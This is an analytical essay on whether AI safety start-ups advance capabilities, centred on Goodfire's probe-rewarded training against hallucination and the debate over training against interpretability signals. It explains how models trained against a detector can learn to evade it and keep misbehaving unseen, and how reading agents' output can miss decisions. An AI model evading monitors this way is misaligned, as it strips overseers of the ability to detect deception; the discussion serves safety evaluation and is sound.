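An alignment tax is the extra cost of building a safe AI system instead of an equally capable one without the protection. *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes looking for safety methods that make a system more capable, so that developers adopt them out of self-interest. For example, if a monitor costs a company $10,000 a month and prevents $40,000 of damage, the company gains $30,000 by using it. Even a method that is expensive at first might eventually be worth using. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares such methods to precision-guided weapons, which began as million-dollar prototypes and became affordable.

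The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful and less likely to give dangerous answers than the version that had only been pretrained. One commenter objected that this result combines two effects, because learning to answer questions makes a model more useful and arguably more dangerous, while learning to refuse some of them makes it safer and slightly less useful. Another commenter argued that RLHF only teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which could conceal the worst failures.

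The post also gives the example of rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of just the final answer. It credits this method with making OpenAI's o1 models more capable and more resistant to jailbreaks. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly documented whether o1's training used the method, so o1 is weak evidence for the method.

A method can also have a negative tax without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. If it makes every system 10% more capable, developers will adopt it eagerly, and dangerous systems will improve along with safe ones. The post accepts this point and favours only methods whose safety benefit comes with the capability gain.

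*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, by the consultancy AE Studio and several co-authors, argues that capability gains from safety start-ups would be negligible because so many more people already work on capabilities. Suppose there are 250 units of capability work and one unit of safety work, and a start-up adds five units of capability work and one of safety work. Safety work would double, while capability work would grow by only 2%. This is a good argument about effort, but it doesn't account for discoveries that spread to other developers. If every developer adopted a training method that made its capability work 5% more efficient, the gain would be worth 12.5 units, not five.

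The co-authors also cite a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Even a tiny probability counts as "some", so a cautious researcher could disagree too, and the result is weak evidence of support for work with large spillovers. One co-author guessed that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving safety progress, but offered no calculation.

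### Arguments that would excuse any AI company

Some of these defences would work equally well for a company that had nothing to do with safety:

| Defence | What it needs | Would it also excuse an ordinary AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data improves safety tools | Transfer to later systems and dangerous failures | No |
| Safety-minded founders can act before the market does | Products that address dangers customers haven't yet met | No |
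| Venture capital can fund large-scale safety work | Revenue prospects, and a decision to spend the money on safety | Yes, if a promise to spend it later is enough |
| A place in the supply chain lets a company add protections | Widespread use, and a decision to add them | Yes, if the company already has the customers |
| Safety can pay for itself | A safety benefit that customers' savings don't measure | Yes, if any drop in errors counts as safety |
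| Successful founders can fund more safety work | Profit and generosity | Yes |

The defence based on founders' future wealth is the easiest to extend to companies that do no safety work. Ho thought that all the businesses on his list could put a founder in a strong position to help later, even those with a less direct effect on catastrophic risk. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay went further, advising founders to build whatever sells, then use the added money and staff to build a second product. By that standard, even a company that makes AI advertising software could count as a safety company, because it might build a safety product later.

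Anthropic is the best evidence that such money can materialize, but its valuation comes from building frontier models. The LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders* called for more founders in the field, and a commenter replied that the central examples of such founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Someone who thinks those companies made the world more dangerous won't see their donations as a reason to encourage more founders.

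*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* relies on a different motive, fear of lawsuits and fines. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok produced an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. The example supports the claim that legal pressure changes how AI companies behave. It is weaker support for the case for safety start-ups, because xAI could restrict its own product without buying anything from one, and a non-profit could supply the tools just as well if the law required them.

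Ordinary sales of a safety tool would reduce the risk from more dangerous systems only if the tool's improvements transfer to those systems, and how well they transfer will differ from one tool to the next. Hobbhahn therefore suggests that funders pay researchers for six months to find out whether their work could become a safety product before the researchers choose a legal form. The money would become an investment if they started a company and a donation if they started a non-profit. The researchers would still have to judge the transfer themselves, however, even though starting a company could make them much richer.

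## An experiment in training on interpretability signals, and the dispute over it

Goodfire has published one experiment in enough detail for outsiders to check the charge that the company uses interpretability to build capabilities. In February 2026, its researchers used a language model's internal activity to train the model to hallucinate less, or state fewer falsehoods as fact, and reported a 58% reduction. Many safety researchers object to the method whatever its results, because they expect it to teach models to evade the tools meant to expose them.

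### What Goodfire means by intentional design

A developer who trains a model on text has to accept everything the model learns from it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on sums worked out in pirate slang, which gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. The developer usually discovers this after training, changes the data and tries again. Goodfire wants intentional design to show developers what the model is about to learn from each example, so they can keep the arithmetic and drop the slang.

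Goodfire's simplest way of seeing what an example would teach uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. At each word *t*, the training program calculates a gradient *g*(*t*), a list of numbers showing how changes in the model's internal activity would change its penalty. A feature with pattern *d*ᵢ and strength *f*ᵢ(*t*) then gets the score

*s*ᵢ = average over *t* of *f*ᵢ(*t*) × (*d*ᵢ · *g*(*t*))

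where *d*ᵢ · *g*(*t*) measures how closely the gradient lines up with the pattern. A large score means that the example pushes hard on that feature. The pirate text pushed on features for pirate speech, but also on features for encouraging language and for sentences that open with "So". A second language model with written instructions could go through such a list and decide what to keep.

Deleting the unwanted part of the gradient fails. The penalty still favours pirate slang, so training changes the weights in some other way that produces it. Goodfire calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change. The company looks instead for methods that remove the pressure to learn the habit.

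Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, gave an example in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him and Dan Balsam, the company's technology chief. Suppose a coding exercise has a loophole that lets a model earn points without doing the work. If the instructions forbid cheating and the model earns points by cheating anyway, it also learns to ignore instructions. Developers can make the model learn much less from cheating by telling it that cheating is fine in this exercise, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting.

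The hallucination experiment is an early case of intentional design, but it uses ordinary reinforcement learning rather than editing gradients. The reward score comes from a model's internals.

### How the experiment worked

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can easily check the answer, as with arithmetic or code. To check a long answer about legal history, someone has to look up dozens of facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to replace most of this fact-checking with probes of the model's internal activity. Earlier research had found that this activity can carry information about whether a statement is true even when the model's written answer is wrong.

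The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google with about 12 billion weights. Their roughly 20,000 training prompts came from Longfact++, a collection of questions that require long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. They added an instruction to include many specific details, which gave the model more chances to be wrong.

A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels. It split Gemma's answers into about 5 million claims, around 65 per answer, and checked each one twice by searching the web. It labeled 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided, including any on which the two checks disagreed.

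The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's internal activity, one to find where each factual claim begins and ends and the other to estimate the probability that the claim is false. On claims not used in training, the second probe gave a random false claim a higher score than a random true one about 94% of the time.

When the estimate reaches 0.7, Gemma gets a separate prompt to write a short passage maintaining, retracting or correcting the suspect claim. In one answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. It then added that it knew of no blocked deal in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini accepted this as a retraction because the date was wrong; the Commission blocked the deal in 2019. A correction would have had to replace the error with accurate information.

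Gemma was bad at this before training. Only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, although 69% of its retractions were sound. Gemini graded about 660,000 of these passages, and the researchers trained two more probes to predict its grades, one for corrections and one for retractions. These probes provided the main part of the reward:

reward = legibility × substantiveness × probe score

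The original Gemma judges whether the passage is readable and whether it specifies what was wrong. An unreadable passage earns −0.2, and one that is vague or maintains the claim earns nothing. For a correction that passes these checks, the reward is the probe's estimate that it succeeded, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The upper limit falls to 0.65 if a stricter check finds that the correction isn't specific enough.

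Retractions are easier to write, so the researchers reduced the reward for them. If *p* is the retraction probe's estimate, the reward is 0.65 × (*p* − λ), with the same limits applied to *p* − λ. λ starts at zero, and at each step the program adds 0.2 × (*r* − 0.4), where *r* is the current share of passages that are retractions. When *r* is above 0.4, λ rises and the reward for retracting falls. With λ at 0.1, for example, a correction that scores 0.8 and passes the stricter check gets a reward of 0.8, but a retraction with the same score gets only 0.455.

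Gemma wrote 32 passages for each suspect claim, and the training program made those with above-average rewards more likely. Training ran for 360 steps, with 32,768 passages per step. The probes computed each reward from the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new passage. The model in training received only the resulting number, and the probes never used that model's activity.

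### Where the 58% comes from

The researchers tested the system on 999 new prompts. Whenever the probe flagged a claim, the trained model wrote 32 passages. The system took the most common choice among them, picked the passage with the best probe score, inserted it into the answer and let the model continue writing. Averages over three test runs, worked out from the paper's results, show how the reduction builds up:

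| | False claims per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, passages inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| After counting errors that the passages resolve and create | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model writing better answers on its own. A customer who used the model without the monitoring equipment would get just those 10 points.

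The next 35 points come from the effect of the inserted passages on the rest of the answer. An early error no longer leads to later ones, and the model seems to become more careful after it has corrected itself a few times, though the researchers don't yet know how this works. The answers also make slightly fewer claims, about 59 instead of 64, but that change is too small to explain the drop. The last 13 points come from errors that the passages themselves correct.

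Training on interpretability signals therefore accounts for roughly 25 points of the 58%. Gemma without this training achieves about 31% if it has the same monitoring and inserts its own, much worse passages. The trained model reaches about 57% with one passage per flagged claim, and choosing the best of 32 passages adds one or two points. If nobody inserts the passages, the trained model gets 31%, but that figure counts errors as resolved even though the main answer still contains them.

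Training increased the share of correctly flagged errors resolved by a single passage from 17% to 52%, according to Gemini's grading. The share had already reached 53% after 60 of the 360 steps, almost entirely through retractions. The model then shifted towards corrections because the value of retractions fell. In the final system, the probe catches 56% of false claims. The model corrects 22% of those, retracts 36% and mishandles the other 42%.

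The trained model also abandons true claims too easily. Before training, Gemma stood by 29% to 43% of the true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake. Afterwards it stood by almost none, which makes sense because maintaining a claim never earned a reward. As a result, it withdraws or changes roughly one true claim per answer. Prasad and colleagues subtract this damage before arriving at 58%.

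The damage sometimes went beyond the loss of a single fact. After inventing details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxation, Gemma retracted them by suggesting that the case did not exist. In an answer about another real case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, it corrected a detail, later denied knowing of any such case, and then alternated between describing the case and retracting the description. About 3% of answers broke down in this way.

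### Reliability, cost and new ability

The experiment shows a real gain in reliability. Most of the gain comes from Gemma retracting errors rather than fixing them. When it fixes an error, it uses facts it already had in its weights. Scores on ten standard tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly moved, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Nothing in the results suggests that Gemma can do a kind of task it couldn't do before.

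However, the benchmark result is only partly reassuring, because a test that misses most of a model's mathematical ability could also miss a decline in it. On one mathematics test, the researchers measured the original Gemma at 23%, while Google reports 84%. They think different prompts and ways of extracting the answers may explain such gaps.

The cost result matters more for the argument about capabilities. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 training steps, at $35 per thousand searches. Running the probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less. This comparison excludes the labels used to train the probes, which took about a million requests to check claims and another 660,000 to grade passages. At the same price per request, the labels would cost roughly $60,000, and the saving for a single training run would be more than fivefold.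 Reusing the probes for many runs would bring the saving closer to 90-fold.

Probes could help score much more than factual errors. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on work that takes an expert an hour to mark, and a probe that predicts the expert's marks might remove that limit. The researchers want to try the method on flattery and on needlessly long code. Goodfire also hopes that intentional design will let models learn from far fewer examples, which would clearly be a capability gain. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that if one example could teach what now takes 100, a developer could use 100 times as much computing power on it. For now, he said, some of the methods add a substantial cost instead.

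It is harder to say how much of the result depends on interpretability. The researchers also had Gemma mark its own passages out of ten. Using the probes to select the best of 256 passages resolved 34% of flagged errors, compared with 22% using Gemma's marks. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on Gemma's marks hallucinated more, but the researchers didn't repeat that run with the final method. They also trained Gemma to imitate the passages in the labelled data, without reinforcement learning. In a single run, this gave a 39% reduction but didn't improve the model's unaided answers.

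A tougher test would compare Goodfire's method with an ordinary reward model, a network trained to predict grades from text. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argued that a reward model with a simple output layer is basically a probe on a network's last layer. If so, Goodfire's method may be closer to standard practice than either its admirers or its critics think. Goodfire's paper argues that probes need less data and leave less room for odd solutions, but it reports no comparison of the two on the same grades. The researchers also didn't train Gemma directly on Gemini's verdicts, which would show how much is lost by using probes instead.

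Gemini also judged the final test, using the same instructions it had used to label the training data. Any systematic mistake it makes could have passed into the probes and then into the trained model, where it would look like an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Their evidence covers only one small model and one type of question, and no outside group appears to have published a replication.

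### Why critics call it forbidden

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had argued against it in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes both.

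The argument is that training against a detector selects for deception the detector misses, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. If a detector catches 90 of a model's 100 deceptive answers, training that punishes what it catches will get rid of those 90 and leave the other 10. The detector will then find almost nothing, although the model is still deceptive. If undetected deception still earns reward, further training will make it more common. Laboratory experiments have found that models trained against a monitor can keep misbehaving while the signs the monitor looks for disappear.

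This would deprive safety researchers of a tool they hope to rely on. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed keeping interpretability as a "test set", something developers use only to examine a finished model. If developers train on the signals that auditors use, a model could pass the audit because it has learned to pass. Critics therefore fear both that safety money is paying for better chatbots and that the same work might make it harder to detect when a model is lying.

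### How well Goodfire's replies hold up

McGrath agrees that the crudest version of the technique fails. If a developer connects a probe to the model during training and backpropagates through it, the gradient gives exactly the changes to the model's internal activity that would avoid detection. The model can then keep the behaviour that the probe was meant to detect.

The frozen copy prevents this because the reward depends only on the text, so changes in the trained model's internal activity don't affect the reward unless they change what it writes. The model could still cheat by writing passages that the frozen copy's activity marks as good corrections when they aren't. The tripled success rate in Gemini's grading is some evidence against this. If the model had mainly learned to fool the probes, its rewards would have risen while Gemini went on rejecting its corrections. McGrath doubts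 that a model could learn to fool both the probes and a grader that searches the web, since it would have to guess what the search would find.

Goodfire also stresses that its probe can still detect hallucinations in the trained model, and the paper's results support this. The probe caught about 62% of false claims in the original Gemma's answers and 61% in the trained model's. But training never rewarded the model for evading that probe, which was used only to select claims for the model to reconsider. The result shows that training didn't ruin the probe by accident, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens to a detector when a model is rewarded for evading it.

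The probes that scored the passages offer a better test, because the model did earn reward from them. The researchers moved these probes from the frozen copy to the trained model and used them to choose among its passages. The chosen passages resolved about 55% of flagged errors whether the probes ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. This supports the method, although scoring with the frozen copy had already removed most of the incentive to disturb the trained model's own activity.

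It is unclear how long this would last. Goodfire says the approach kept working through billions of tokens, or word fragments, of reinforcement learning. McGrath said that when they trained the model for too long, it became incoherent before it learned to exploit the probes, so the researchers stopped. A stronger model might stay coherent for longer and have more time to learn to exploit them.

Hallucination is also an easy case for the method. Gemma could earn plenty of reward by admitting that it didn't know something, and nothing in the experiment rewarded bluffing. In commercial post-training, human raters often prefer confident answers and can't always check them. Balsam suggested that such competing rewards might change the outcome, and McGrath agreed that testing this would make a good experiment. It would come much closer to the situation the critics worry about, where the model can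 gain reward from the behaviour that the detector is used to penalise.

FAR AI, a non-profit research group, published a study of similar setups a few days after Goodfire's paper, and it is the nearest thing to an independent test. According to McGrath, FAR AI found that training through the probe fails at once and that a good probe matters a great deal, because a weak one puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour. Balsam added that some of FAR AI's setups did teach models to evade detection. If these accounts are right, the critics are right about some designs and Goodfire may be right about others, so a developer would have to test the exact design it planned to use.

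Goodfire doesn't claim more than this for large models. McGrath said that nobody should use these methods on a frontier training run given today's understanding of them. Balsam said he wouldn't currently use them to make a model less deceptive, and that for some purposes it might never be wise to use them. He prefers problems like hallucination, where researchers can measure the result and mistakes do little harm. He also pointed out that Goodfire sells tools for monitoring models in use, so it would damage its business if its training methods made models impossible to monitor.

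Goodfire defends its work as the development of an alignment method, but it advises against using the method for now on deception, the problem that most worries safety researchers. The uses it does recommend are mostly ones that improve a product.

### A design in which the loop stays open

Byrnes thinks the argument against the technique is completely right for language models, but he doesn't think it covers every possible AI. His counterexample is the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. In his view, some innate mechanism must therefore read the brain's learned beliefs and turn them into reward. If evolution trains people on their own thoughts, it is odd that they don't all learn to believe their friends are fine.

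His explanation is that the brain keeps beliefs and desires apart and updates them differently. In a simplified version of his model, a thought is a list of numbers *b*, and its appeal is a weighted sum *w* · *b*. Prediction errors change the system that produces *b*, while reward changes only the weights *w*. Someone who learns that a friend is ill may come to want different things, but the unpleasant feeling doesn't directly change that belief. The signal computed from the beliefs therefore can't directly corrupt them.

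A language model has no such division, so reinforcement learning can change any of its weights, including those that produce the activity a probe measures. Byrnes's post therefore doesn't justify training today's chatbots against detectors. One reader proposed limiting the updates to the weights that hold a model's "desires", but conceded that such weights may not exist.

Byrnes weakened his claim on 13 February 2026. If a system with a deception probe happens to try a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the plan earns reward and the system will repeat it, even though nothing in the design pushed it to invent that plan. A plan that only partly escapes the probe could also lead the system step by step to one that escapes completely. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than the same technique in a language model, because reward can't directly rewrite the system's beliefs.

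The correction applies to Goodfire's frozen copy as well. The copy's activity can't be trained to hide anything, just as the beliefs in Byrnes's design can't. Freezing the copy makes evasion harder for the trained model to find, but if the model happens to write a passage that evades the probes, reinforcement learning will still make such passages more common.

### Keeping something back for the test

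Goodfire proposes to address the test-set problem by training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run millions of times, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A test happens once before release, so it can use slower methods, such as a second model that gives verbal answers to questions about the first model's internal activity. Goodfire admits that this is hypothetical. It also notes that its most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade detection by one of them might evade the others.

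Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should find out. Goodfire's essay thanks him for comments, but his argument doesn't depend on Goodfire. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers already train on a model's answers, and he sees no reason in principle to treat its internal activity differently. That activity might also reveal things that answers can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

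He worries about some versions more than others. A developer who keeps retraining the probe as the model changes would catch more evasions at first, but might end up with a model that no probe can read. If the probe stayed fixed, a new one trained afterwards would probably still work. He also guesses that using internals purely to improve capabilities would harm audits less than using them to make a model safe, because training a model to write tidier code puts little pressure on how it represents lying. If he is right, the commercial uses that critics dismiss as capabilities work are the least likely to break safety tools. Training against hallucination falls somewhere in between, because a probe for false statements is similar to a lie detector.

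One critic in the comments rejected Nanda's comparison between answers and internal activity. The critic argued that an auditor can still examine a model's written reasoning and internal activity if the developer trains only on its answers, but has nothing further to examine if the developer trains on the internal activity too. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many different signals, so a simple probe might stop working while a more complex one, or a probe for a different concept, still works.

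The critic also expected developers to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, adopting a method that seemed to stop models from cheating in training unless someone had already shown that it taught evasion. Nanda thought that outsiders could easily run such experiments, but that showing evasion wouldn't be enough. They would also have to show that the method hadn't worked or had broken a tool that auditors need. He doesn't think interpretability is such a tool yet, since he knows of no lie detector that he would trust.

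The participants also disagreed about how soon these methods could reach frontier models. Nanda first thought the change would be a "massive pain" to make in the big developers' training systems, while another participant estimated that it would take a few days. Nanda conceded that a probe used only as a reward, as in Goodfire's experiment, would be easier to add than one that backpropagation runs through. He still expected developers to make the change only for a large gain, and he doubted that Goodfire planned to sell such methods to them.

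Goodfire's later agreement to monitor training inside OpenAI doesn't settle that point. If OpenAI keeps changing a training run until the monitors detect nothing, it is selecting for models that don't trigger the monitors. That pressure is far weaker than a reward on every answer, and it would be absurd to ignore the warnings to avoid it, so OpenAI would also need some tools that it doesn't use to decide when to change training.

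McGrath said that before anyone used intentional design on a frontier model, he would want a test showing that auditors could find hidden problems in the resulting model at least as well as they could without it. For instance, one team could plant a flaw and another could search for it. Outsiders could run such a test on the hallucination method, which Goodfire has described in full, but not yet on some of the company's other training methods. McGrath said Goodfire was withholding those partly for commercial reasons and partly in case they turn out to be dangerous.

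## What other customers have gained, and how much it adds to AI capabilities

The hallucination experiment made one small chatbot more reliable. Goodfire has also published results on reasoning models, new materials, genetic disease, blood tests and the tendency of language models to recite their training data. It advertises most of these to customers on its website. Goodfire and its partners measured nearly all of these themselves, so it matters a lot what they compared the results with.

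### Stopping a model that has already settled on an answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and every word uses computing power. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models keep writing after their internal activity already points to the final answer. The researchers, from Goodfire and Harvard, tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on MMLU-Redux (about 5,300 multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics).

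An ordinary probe that reads the activity at a single word did little better than guessing. A probe that learns which words of the reasoning to give most weight did better. At any point in the reasoning, it estimates the probability that the model will choose each of the answers A, B, C and D. Once one of these probabilities passes a threshold, the operator can stop the model and use the probe's answer.

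With a threshold of 95%, this cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text on MMLU-Redux by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy. With a threshold of 80%, it cut the text on GPQA-Diamond by 50%, again keeping 97% of its accuracy. The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 80% and 30% respectively "with similar accuracy", so the savings depend on where the operator sets the threshold. At 97% of its accuracy, a model that would have answered 90 questions correctly answers about 87. That loss may be acceptable for a trivia app, but a hospital would probably pay for the full reasoning to avoid it.

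The savings are largest on questions where reasoning contributes least to the answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options three times, although the probe had given one of them over 90% confidence from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy rose gradually as the model wrote, which suggests that the reasoning was helping the model reach its answer. A customer with mostly easy questions could get some of the same savings by turning reasoning off. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't finish a computer program or a legal memo.

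Other researchers had already found ways to cut reasoning short. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), published eleven months before Goodfire's paper, described a method that needs no training and reported better results with fewer words on ten tests of mathematics, science and programming. *TERMINATOR* (2026), published the same month as Goodfire's, proposed another method and cited several more. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), probes saved 39% of the reasoning text but kept only 89% of the accuracy. They still beat the simple rule of always stopping at the same point, especially on long competition mathematics problems. Probes seem to be a good way to decide when to stop, but developers would have had early stopping without Goodfire.

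The same probe that can cut a customer's bill can also expose a weakness in a common safety method, monitoring agents by reading what they write. Boppana and colleagues asked a second language model to read the reasoning and identify when the first had committed to an answer. On the easy questions, it detected this much later than the probe did. A company that relies only on reading its agents' output could miss a decision in the same way.

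### Materials, genes and blood tests

Radical AI, a company that designs materials using robotic laboratories, wanted better suggestions about what to make. It worked with Goodfire on MatterGen, a diffusion model that generates crystal structures by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. They were looking for materials with a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) of 4 to 6 electronvolts.

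According to Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, only 15% of the candidates from a version of MatterGen trained for this purpose fell in that range, and only 6.5% were also stable, new and different from the rest of the batch. Goodfire trained a probe to predict the finished material's band gap from the model's internal activity partway through generation. The program accepts any step that improves the prediction. It sometimes accepts a step that worsens the prediction, but less often the worse the step is.

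This produced 27% to 30% more usable candidates, so a batch of 1,000 would contain about 84 instead of 65. It also beat the standard method, which pushes the model harder towards the target, at every strength Goodfire tried. But a customer could get roughly the same number by generating 1,300 candidates the old way. Which approach uses less computing depends on how much the rejected steps use, and Goodfire doesn't report that. The band gaps are computer estimates, and the partners didn't report making any of the materials.

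Goodfire is working with the Mayo Clinic to predict which changes in human DNA cause disease. The work uses Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all forms of life. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe trained on the differences in Evo 2's internal activity between normal and altered sequences. On single-letter changes from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, the probe ranked a random disease-causing variant above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. The figure was 99.1% for short insertions and deletions, which the probe had never seen in training.

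Goodfire reports that this beats earlier tools, including ones that analyze only proteins and so miss many of the relevant mutations. It then trained more probes to estimate what each variant disrupts, and had a language model explain the results in writing. A second language model graded 154 of these explanations at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes. The work is still in peer review, but outsiders can check the predictions for all 4.2 million variants in the open dataset *EVEE* (2026).

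The known variants may be easier than the ones doctors most need help with. ClinVar lists about 2 million variants as having uncertain significance, often because the evidence about them is thin, and nobody can score the probe on those yet. It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to interpretability. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reported that Evo 2 could predict the effects of variants without extra training, and its developers had already built a classifier on the model's internal activity for one breast-cancer gene. Goodfire staff co-authored that paper, but many machine-learning researchers would call this kind of classifier transfer learning. Google DeepMind (2025) released one rival approach, AlphaGenome, which scores a variant by comparing its predictions for the normal and altered DNA.

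The goal of the Alzheimer's project was to learn something from a model. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, which can detect the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, but the company didn't know which signals the model used. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and found nine features that accounted for most of the model's performance. All nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

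The researchers then built a simple classifier from fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It ranked a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers built on two kinds of signal from earlier research scored 55% and 54%. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 95% for fragment length, and from 29% to 79% for the better of the older signals. These ranges overlap so much that fragment length may be no better than the older signals.

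Goodfire acknowledges this and adds that fragment length might reflect how the laboratories handled the samples, not the disease. Even so, the project produced a hypothesis that a biologist can test, which a more accurate black box would not have done. The biotechnology news site GEN reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time. Goodfire also tells prospective customers that the work gave Prima Mente ideas for improving its model's design, so even this project may have added somewhat to AI capabilities.

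### Deleting what a model has memorised

Language models sometimes recite long passages from their training data, which can violate copyright or expose private information. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights responsible. They write each block of weights *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ

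Here *v*ⱼ is a common pattern in the activity entering the block, *u*ᵢ is a common pattern in the gradients leaving it, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the size of the piece. Each piece's score is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strong *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are across a large sample of text. A piece that helps with grammar scores highly because it matters to almost every sentence, while a piece that stores one poem scores low because it matters a lot to that poem but hardly at all on average. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pieces that together make up 60% of the total score and delete the rest.

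Goodfire tried this edit on three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Before the edit, the model completed almost every test passage word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of those from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. After an earlier method that needs a list of passages to forget, the model completed 6% and 60%. But after a standard way of compressing a matrix, which uses no data, it completed 3% and 17.5%, about the same as with Goodfire's method.

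After the edit, the model kept between 95% and 106% of its original scores on the logic tests, so some rose and others fell. It kept only 66% to 74% on arithmetic and 74% to 86% on questions that required it to recall facts. In one word problem, the edited model copied the original's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also became worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer might accept these losses to avoid a copyright lawsuit, but would not make the edit to improve the model's capabilities.

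The edit did clearly improve an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues had given random labels to a tenth of its training pictures, and removing what the model had memorised raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67% to 72%. But the same kind of model trained on correct labels scored 77%, so a customer would do better to correct the labels before training.

Sorting the results by their main effect shows how few involve a new ability:

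| Main effect | Result | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50–68% less reasoning text, at 97% of accuracy | Letting the model finish | Goodfire and Harvard |
| Reliability | 27–30% more usable candidate materials | The usual way of guiding MatterGen | Goodfire and Radical AI, by computer estimate |
| Reliability | Much less recitation, but worse arithmetic and recall | An earlier forgetting method and simple compression | Goodfire |
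| New ability, in part | Disease predictions and explanations for many kinds of DNA variant | Existing prediction tools | Goodfire and partners; open data |
| Scientific knowledge | Fragment length as a possible sign of Alzheimer's | Two older blood signals | Goodfire and partners, on 25 people |

### Does a prompt work just as well?

Goodfire's first product let customers steer a model by turning features up or down. A customer who wants a chatbot to talk about baseball could do that, or could just tell it to talk about baseball. In January 2025, *AxBench* (2025) put such methods in direct competition. It asks a model to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, and another model grades the result from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

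score = 3 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

If any grade is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model can't score well just by repeating "baseball" in every sentence. Prompting scored highest by a wide margin. Sparse autoencoders, then the field's most fashionable tool, also scored below several simple methods, including LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at spotting harmful requests, and the team moved to other work.

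Sparse autoencoders have since done somewhat better at steering models. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that many features had the wrong labels. They matched features to the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. The features they selected steered Google's Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompting.

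However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. A customer usually starts with a concept and may find that no good feature for it exists. They point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train models to follow prompts, but that won't matter much to a customer who only wants the better result. They describe steering as controlled damage to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

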